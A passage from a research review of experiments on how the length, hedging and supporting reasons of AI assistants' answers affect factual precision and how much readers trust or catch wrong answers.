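So about 89.5 per cent of the claims in the extra words are correct, compared with 94.5 per cent in the first 100. The same calculation gives 89.9 per cent for the second 100 words and 89.4 per cent for the last 300. On these assumptions, nearly all of the decline comes right after the first 100 words, and accuracy hardly changes after that. This is only an approximation, because GPT-4o wrote every biography from scratch rather than extending a shorter one, but another result from Zhao and colleagues fits it. In the biographies they used for a later test, precision was 97.1 per cent in the first sentence, 92.0 per cent in the second and 90.8 per cent in everything after the first.

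Whether the extra words are worth including depends on how much harm errors do. At one claim per ten words, the 400 extra words add about 36 correct claims and 4 wrong ones, an accuracy of about 90%. If an error does twice as much harm as a correct claim does good, the threshold from the earlier calculation is 0.7, and the extra claims are well above it on average. If an error does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.92, which only the claims in the first 100 words meet.

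The checking system agreed with human judges on 89 per cent of claims, so it made some mistakes. If these were equally common at every length, they would not create a downward trend. However, later claims tend to be more obscure, and an obscure claim can be true but hard to confirm with one search. Some of the measured decline may therefore occur because later claims are harder to check.

### Why precision falls

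Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. The first is *error propagation*, in which one mistake leads to others. To test it, they marked each claim as supported or unsupported and calculated how strongly the marks were correlated at different distances between claims. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

They also introduced errors on purpose, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from the altered sentence. The precision of the first sentence fell by 14 points, as intended. The precision of the second fell by only half a point, and the accuracy of the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 per cent.

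The second explanation, *long context*, is that the model may make more mistakes because it has more text to keep track of. To test this, the researchers asked for a section on a person's early life followed by 200 words on their career, and checked only the career section. Its precision was 92.5 per cent after about 100 words on early life and 92.3 per cent after about 400. When the first section was about personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

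Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, *facts exhaustion*, in which a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details when it has to keep writing. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Each part got the same total number of words in both conditions, because the one-part condition used two biographies. Spreading the words over two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5 to 85.4 per cent.

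This suggests that going deeper into a topic lowers accuracy more than writing the same number of words on a broader one. It also gives some support to shortening side details when the model is unsure, because a model with little information about a person's childhood is more likely to be wrong if it has to write 400 words about it. But the researchers did not measure how confident GPT-4o was in each claim, so they have only indirect evidence that it turned to facts it was less sure of.

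Facts exhaustion also does not explain every mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says that he was Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version wrongly says he was appointed in 2009. This error concerns an event that the shorter version had already covered, so it did not come from adding a more obscure fact.

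ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this kind of inconsistency directly. They put 3,000 factual questions to 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, first one at a time and then in groups of five as a single long question. The requested facts were the same both times, so the models could not run out of easy ones. Nearly all the models were still more accurate on the separate questions. Between 22 and 27 per cent of facts were right in one format and wrong in the other, and most of these were right when the model answered the question alone.

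Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent for the first requested fact to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. Some of this fall may come from the questions, which another model generated from Wikipedia articles, possibly with the best-known facts first.

ul Islam and colleagues also found that mistakes came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent at the start of the series. They interpret this as errors building on each other. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a model that has just got three facts wrong is probably dealing with a subject it knows little about. It could then get the fourth wrong even if the earlier mistakes had no effect on it.

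An experiment that changes the earlier text avoids this problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) studied more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer. In one task, the model reads a string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner, A with T and C with G. The researchers corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written, then had it write the next one again. Corrupting earlier letters made the next one more likely to be wrong. Correcting earlier mistakes helped, but the effect was smaller. Length also lowered accuracy by itself, though 95 per cent of that loss had occurred by about the 67th letter.

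So error propagation can be strong, even though Zhao and colleagues found very little of it. One likely reason for the difference is how much of the earlier text was wrong. A wrong birthday is one false detail in a mostly true text, while Amit and colleagues found that the share of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered most. Copying out DNA letters is also not much like recalling facts about a person. For ordinary descriptions, the biography experiments are the better guide, but they cover only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

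A system that shortens an answer by removing its doubtful parts has to tell right parts from wrong ones within that answer. Amit and colleagues also report that many models' token probabilities did this poorly for the smallest units, such as one letter or one number, with a discrimination of only 0.45 to 0.7. Discrimination was clearly better for whole lines, so it may be safer to judge larger pieces of text.

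### Instructions to be brief

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that large models became much more accurate when told to be brief. Four large models got 40.2 per cent of a set of problems right under ordinary prompts. When the prompts limited them to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension, their accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points. The accuracy of three small models fell by 3.1 points.

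However, Hakim ran this test on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt would probably help on problems selected this way, because the large models had failed so many of them. The result does not show how brevity would affect answers to the other 92 per cent.

The benefit also had limits within the chosen problems. On reading comprehension, the large models did not catch up with the small ones at all. When the prompts asked for only the answer, with no reasoning, both groups became less accurate. A brevity instruction removes some of the words the model uses to work out its answer.

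Brevity can do more harm when a question assumes something false. Phare is a set of tests from Giskard, a company that checks AI systems for safety and security problems. For *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned stories from satirical websites into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. There is no such plan, but one model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

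The researchers tested 17 models under two conditions. In the neutral condition, they asked the model to answer the user's questions or gave it no instruction. In the other, they asked for a concise or brief answer, or one "in a few words". Each model gave about 440 replies in each condition. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the replies by majority vote. A reply passed if it did not present the satirical claim as fact.

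Asking for brevity had a statistically significant effect on 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20 per cent. The other six, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant effect, so writing less does not necessarily reduce resistance to misinformation.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that pressure to be brief can make a model leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. A correction has to state that the premise is wrong and often explain why, while going along with the premise may take one word. But lack of room is probably not the whole explanation. A reply also passed if it disclaimed knowledge of the supposed event, and "I know of no such plan" is only six words. An instruction to answer in a few words may also imply that the user wants a name, which makes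 "Italy" look like the right kind of reply. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

The first version of Phare left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Giskard added them in a second version, described in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025). Reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that the user stated openly, but no better when the false claim was hidden in a leading question. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination (making things up) little or no better than models from 18 months earlier. The second version does not report the effect of brevity instructions separately, so it is unclear whether they still do as much harm, but the tendency to hallucinate remained at the end of 2025.

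### Why both results can be true

Both sets of experiments tested GPT-4o. Its shorter biographies were more accurate, but it was worse at resisting false premises when told to be brief. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

Zhao and colleagues counted errors per claim in open descriptions. A request for a biography contains no mistake to correct, and the model can choose which facts to include. With less space, it can raise its precision by leaving out obscure facts, because the score doesn't penalise omissions.

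In the Phare test, the model cannot choose an easier fact, because the user has asked about one particular thing. The most useful reply is that this thing does not exist. The reply "Italy" contains one claim, which is false, so its factual precision is zero. In 60 words, the model might explain that no country has announced such a plan and that the story comes from a satirical website, and suggest that the user check where they read it. The longer reply contains more claims that could be wrong, but it is much more likely to be right about the one that matters. In the terms used earlier, the correction is the main conclusion, whereas the extra words in a biography are mostly side details.

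The two experiments also cover different ranges of length. The shortest biographies had about 100 words, while some of the Phare instructions were to answer in only a few. An answer cut from 500 words to 100 loses detail but still has plenty of room to say that a question rests on a mistake, which a five-word answer may not.

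## Experiments on how length changes what readers believe

Adding words to an answer can change how much readers believe it, even if it makes the answer no more accurate. The theoretical case for writing more when unsure depends on whether the extra reasons help readers catch mistakes or make readers more likely to trust them. Researchers test this by asking people how likely an AI's answer is to be right and comparing their ratings with how often the AI is right.

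### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Steyvers and colleagues, whose question about the two carts appeared earlier, ran the most direct test of length. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, called the participant's *human confidence*. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o mini.

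In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. Their confidence was poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with a discrimination score of about 0.6 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence scores. Readers' confidence was also less well calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.26 for readers and 0.10 for the model, a difference the researchers call the *calibration gap*. The gap was much smaller for the trivia questions, with errors of 0.17 and 0.14. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers.

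Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, which left out many easy ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 per cent of a large sample of trivia questions, but on only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. A reader who knew the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. This does not explain the readers' poor discrimination, which would be the same if they lowered every rating by ten points.

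The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34 and the bare statements about 9. Longer explanations made readers more confident. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations against bare statements, the Bayes factor was over 100.

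Longer explanations made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. Readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect.

The evidence is strongest for a difference between giving no reasons and giving a short explanation, though a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. This suggests that one sentence of explanation is enough to make an answer more convincing, and that cutting an assistant's explanations from 100 words to 30 would not avoid the effect.

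The explanations also differed in content, because the doubtful ones included reasons for doubt. For the two carts, GPT-3.5's short doubtful explanation ended with momentum as the correct answer, although participants were rating the answer "velocity". The long doubtful version ended by returning to velocity. Readers of the short version therefore had a good reason to be less confident, whatever its length. If such differences occurred often, some of the apparent effect of length came from the explanations' content.

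All three models date from 2022 to 2024. Newer models write better explanations, and readers have had several more years to get used to fluent AI text. The experiment measured how people react to explanations, so its main result could still hold, but the effect may now be larger or smaller.

### Matching hedges to the model's confidence

Hedges also affected readers' confidence, which was lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". The Bayes factor was over 100 for both differences in all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then asked whether readers would judge answers better if the hedge matched the model's own confidence.

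The researchers simulated a rule that used two confidence thresholds to choose an explanation's wording. For GPT-3.5, the explanation would say that the model was not sure if its confidence was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" if it was above 0.75. No participant used an assistant that followed this rule. Instead, the researchers kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would have chosen, which was about a third of them.

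| Model | Readers' calibration error, default explanations | With matched hedges | Readers' discrimination, default explanations | With matched hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched hedges closed between one third and two thirds of the gap in discrimination between readers and models. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. But calibration error (0.20) and discrimination (0.65) were still better than with the default explanations when averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5.

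The rule varied the hedges without controlling for length, so the ratings it kept came from a mixture of long explanations, short explanations and bare statements. A third experiment, with 81 participants, makes it clearer that the effect came from the hedges. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, with no instruction about length. For the two carts, the rewritten versions give the same reasons in almost the same number of words. Applying the rule to these explanations brought discrimination to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

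This is close to a test of confidence-independent length, and the results were good, but it does not show that the other two policies would do worse, because nobody compared them. The ratings from the second experiment are public, so a researcher could run a similar simulation for length by keeping the bare statements for doubtful answers and the long explanations for confident ones, then doing the reverse, and seeing which set of ratings discriminates better.

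Since longer explanations raise readers' confidence, shortening answers when the assistant is unsure should rightly make readers less confident in them. Lengthening those answers would make readers more confident, unless the hedge outweighed the effect of length. The simulation would have to establish whether length adds anything useful once the assistant has already said "I am not sure".

Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants tell which answers were doubtful, but it did not change the accuracy of their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after reading the AI's, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the AI had been right in 39 per cent. They did not know enough to replace the answers they doubted. Outside the experiment, a reader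 who sees "I am not sure" could look the answer up or ask someone else, so the hedge might be more useful.

### More words or more information

A long explanation usually contains more information as well as more words. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers judged the explanations superficially and used length itself as a cue. Other experiments suggest that the content of the extra words also matters.

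*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied how much information an AI's responses contained. Its 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For each one, they set a slider between 0 and 100 per cent, read an AI's response, and then set the slider again. Low-detail responses contained one source, one fact and at most one statistic, and high-detail responses contained at least two of each. Responses also came in three tones. Low-confidence responses hedged, high-confidence ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones did neither.

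Participants were more likely to change sides when a hedged response was more detailed, as it would be if an assistant gave longer answers when unsure. Their odds of changing sides were about 2.4 times as high as with a hedged response that had little detail, which was the statistical model's baseline (coefficient 0.87). The extra detail also moved their beliefs a further 3.7 points towards the AI's position.

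Removing the hedge from a low-detail response had a similar effect, making the odds of changing sides 2.1 times as high and moving beliefs 5.8 points further. On these estimates, a detailed response with a hedge changed people's minds about as often as a brief one without it. So an assistant that hedges but adds a page of supporting facts may cancel out much of the caution it meant to convey. Compared with hedging, insisting that the answer was certain did not significantly increase the number of people who changed sides, though it did move beliefs by 3.4 points.

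People with weak initial beliefs moved furthest. This matters for AI assistants, because people often consult them about things they do not know.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, and participants judged 63 per cent of them correctly before reading its responses and 80 per cent afterwards. The experiment therefore did not test whether detail would make people believe false claims just as readily. "Detail" meant facts, sources and statistics, and the researchers had told participants not to consult anything else, so a source could make a response more convincing even though participants could not check it.

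A much larger study did include false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 models. Most participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present as many facts as possible.

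The model was most persuasive when told to present facts. This moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight sets of instructions, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the number of claims may not account for the whole difference.

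The extra claims were often less accurate. When told to present facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. At those rates, a conversation would contain nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy declined in longer biographies, but the fall was much steeper here, perhaps because the model was arguing for one side.

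Being false did not seem to make claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but the model did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasion was also not linked to the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to how much information they received, whether or not it was true. This matches the finding that long explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

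Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims rather than words, in conversations meant to persuade. An assistant's answer to a factual question isn't meant to persuade, and the user may have no opinion to defend. Still, the study is large enough that its results are unlikely to be due to chance, and it tested several models from 2024 and 2025.

There is also evidence that extra words can fail to persuade. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said how confident they were in the experts, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. For about half of the participants, it also related them to the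 person's job, studies or hobbies, which added 21 words to a typical 98-word answer.

When the assistant had a neutral tone, these extra words made it less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by 11.5 points without them and by 4.4 points with them. When the assistant used greetings, praise and emojis, confidence fell by 4.0 points without the extra words and by 8.2 points with them, but that difference was not statistically significant. Answer length did not predict how much participants' confidence changed, in the whole sample or in any of the four groups.

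Yazan and colleagues warn that length changed along with the personal references, so they cannot separate the two effects. They could also easily have missed an effect of length, because the group averages ranged only from 98 to 119 words. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, compared explanations of about 100 words with bare statements of 9.

The study is more informative about the content of the extra words. References to someone's hobbies are irrelevant to a flood barrier, and the researchers suggest that such material may have diluted the arguments. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the other two studies, in which the extra material consisted of facts and evidence. If readers respond mainly to what looks like information, padding an answer may do little to change their beliefs. Elaborating with apparent facts and evidence is riskier because readers find such material convincing,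 and a policy of writing longer answers when unsure would add more of it.

### Catching a wrong answer

The persuasion experiments measure how far people move towards an AI's answer, but not whether they can use the explanation to notice that the answer is wrong. In the earlier calculation, the value of extra reasons depended on $d$, the share of wrong conclusions that the reasons let a reader catch. A small experiment gives a first idea of what $d$ might be.

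In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were right, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the researchers' estimates, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

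| Length of the answer | Wrong answers that readers rejected | Right answers that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

When answers were short, readers accepted 75 per cent of the wrong ones and 71 per cent of the right ones, so their judgments were no better than chance. Discrimination, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was 0.48 for short answers, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.55 for long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give readers enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them.

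If these estimates were right, going from short to medium answers would let readers catch about 30 per cent of the wrong conclusions, and going from short to long only about 6 per cent. With the same harm and reading effort as in the earlier calculation, the extra reasons are worth including when the model's confidence is below about 0.83 if $d = 0.3$, but only below about 0.17 if $d = 0.06$. Explanations that differ by a few dozen words could therefore lead to opposite policies.

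The evidence is too limited to support a choice between them. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds only after collecting them, so the short, medium and long answers were to different questions. Only seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three at each length. A single error that was easy to spot could have produced the peak at medium length. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between questions, but it cannot reliably separate difficulty from length with so few questions.

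The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers changed only the final conclusion, so each wrong answer contradicted its own sound reasoning. A careful reader could catch the mistake without knowing anything about the subject. Some participants noticed the switch at the end, but even at medium length readers missed nearly half of the errors.

When a model makes a mistake of its own, its explanation often supports the wrong conclusion, as the long explanations usually did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Readers then have no contradiction to find, so a longer explanation may help them less. An explanation that also gives reasons against its conclusion could affect readers differently.

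Even the short answers here had at least 42 words, more than the typical short explanation in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The results therefore don't show how readers respond to answers of a few words.

### Short answers that are wrong

Even if long explanations make mistakes more convincing, short answers can also do a lot of harm, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had chosen because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

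Participants with no money at stake declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1 and 6 per cent with it. The result was much the same whether the AI's advice appeared automatically or participants had to ask for it.

Participants with access to the AI were also more confident and less accurate. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, participants without the AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with it. Some participants with the AI must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

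Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and were reminded of these terms with every question. Those without the AI declined 41 per cent of questions, while those with it declined 8 per cent. Judging from the accuracy figures, participants without the AI would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions and those with it about 36 cents, compared with nothing for someone who declined every question.

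The advice that had this effect was brief. The researchers told the AI to answer each question briefly, and they reused its replies in the later experiments. In a 41-word reply about the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the AI wrote that the character Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and that the car reflects her practical and resourceful nature. The reply contains no hedge, but Monica actually drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo.

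These experiments did not compare short advice with long advice, so longer replies might have done even more harm. They did not test hedged advice either. The advice was wrong far more often than a typical assistant's would be. Leading models from 2026 often got the other questions right, though all three that Marcoccia and colleagues tried got the one about Monica's car wrong. When an assistant is usually right, it makes sense for people to say "I don't know" less often. The results show how much a brief wrong answer can influence people, but they don't measure how often people will get one.

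They also show that a policy of shortening answers when unsure could remove the wrong part. Deleting the remark about Monica's nature would shorten the reply but leave the false claim about the Fiat. The researchers would have accepted "a car" as correct, so a less specific reply could have been both shorter and right. "I don't know which car she drives" would also have been shorter, and it would have shown participants that declining to answer was reasonable.

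## Experiments and surveys on when readers need reasons

If an assistant shortens its answers when it is unsure, it removes explanations from the answers that are most likely to be wrong, and readers may need those explanations to notice the mistake. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations did not help readers notice mistakes, but most of those explanations argued for the model's own answer. Other studies have tested different kinds of support, such as counterarguments and sources.

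### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

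The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation of up to 250 words, written by a second model to support the answer. A third saw up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The last two groups saw DeepSeek R1's reasoning, one as a summary of under 250 words and the other in full.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
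|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |

The paper's figures differ by about a point in places. It also gives precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that readers accepted). As half of the answers were wrong, these imply

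$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the bare answer, this gives $0.609 \times 0.467 / 0.533$, or 53 per cent. The result is 58 per cent for the one-sided explanation and 47 per cent for the two-sided one, as in the table.

The one-sided explanation made readers accept more answers, both right and wrong. With the two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation had both effects, but their figures show that the summary had them too, to a lesser degree. Readers made as many correct judgments with the full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation, because they accepted more of the right answers.

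The kind of elaboration seems to matter more than its amount. The summary and the one-sided explanation had about the same word limit, but readers accepted seven percentage points more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation. The full reasoning could be far longer than either, yet readers who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no explanation. The two-sided text could be twice as long as the one-sided one, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the counterarguments from that of the extra words. But if extra words tend to make readers more trusting, the counterarguments had to overcome that effect.

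These results rest on about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group. Treating those judgments as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about −3 to 25 points for the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided text. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made four of the judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) provides a partial check. Showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did in an exploratory analysis of cases where the model's own guess was wrong.

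Counterarguments can also be weak. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer consisted only of mistakes that somebody might have made, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result. The possibility of such mistakes is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Weak counterarguments like these resemble the unfounded doubts that GPT-3.5 produced about the two carts, and they may explain why readers rejected more right answers with the two-sided text than with the one-sided text.

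Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how sure the model is. Suppose the reader gains 1 from accepting a right answer and loses 2 from accepting a wrong one. At the rates in the table, the two-sided text is better than the one-sided one when the model's confidence is below about 0.78. If the reader also loses 0.1 by reading the extra half, the threshold falls to about 0.43. The estimates are too uncertain to use these thresholds in practice, but they show how a policy could lengthen doubtful answers by adding counterarguments and omit counterarguments from confident ones.

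Training on user ratings might not produce such a policy. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding the answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the two-sided one, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when the explanation was one-sided.

### Sources and visible mistakes

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. Their 308 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

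| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high because most people in a pilot study had got the chosen questions wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

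Some explanations contained contradictions that could reveal the mistake. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. A bare "yes" would not have given readers that clue. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

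Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65 per cent said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent when it came with one. This favours short answers in a chat, where the user can ask for more. Links also depend on the reader's effort, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, but people who click may be more careful in general.

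In a study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at the Australian research agency CSIRO, 162 participants had the evidence in front of them while they checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. Thirty per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, and a third had an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

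The explanation was the fastest to use, at 25 seconds per judgment, compared with 33 for the paragraphs and 46 for the article. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 81, 83 and 86 per cent. But this hides a large difference in the kind of mistake. If $A$ is the share of all answers that people accepted, $J$ is the share of judgments that were correct, and 30 per cent of answers were wrong, then

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = 0.5 + \frac{A - J}{0.6}$$

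People given the explanation accepted 86.5 per cent of all answers, including nearly all the right ones and about 60 per cent of the wrong ones. People given the full article accepted about 26 per cent of the wrong answers. Those given the paragraphs accepted about 19 per cent of the wrong answers, but also fewer of the right ones, about 84 per cent.

Overall accuracy looked similar because most answers were right. At these rates, readers would make more correct judgments with the explanation if more than about 74 per cent of the answers were right, and with the paragraphs if fewer were. An assistant that gives longer answers when it is unsure adds text to the answers least likely to be right, where one-sided explanations work worst and quoted evidence works best.

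Explanations may generally do less harm than the experiment suggests. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed it to defend the answer. Participants had good reason to trust what looked like an independent check. The harm was also concentrated in lists and summaries. For simple facts such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy.

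### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer, whether or not they describe how the AI reached it. If an AI says that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, the reader has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the reader can check whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a quotation from a trusted encyclopedia lets the reader verify an answer about where Einstein was born.

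Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In only five did the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Three other results showed the same improvement, but in those, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they knew how the studies had turned out, so the comparison illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

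Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea directly. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simple version, a reader with human confidence $p_h$ checks an answer when

$$(1-p_h)\,c > k$$

where $c$ is the harm of accepting a wrong answer and $k$ is the effort of the easiest way to check it. With $c = 2$ and $p_h = 0.8$, checking is worth 0.4. If a large maze takes an effort of 1 to solve and a drawn path takes 0.2 to follow, the reader checks only when there is a path. If a small maze takes 0.1 to solve, the reader checks either way, and the path changes nothing.

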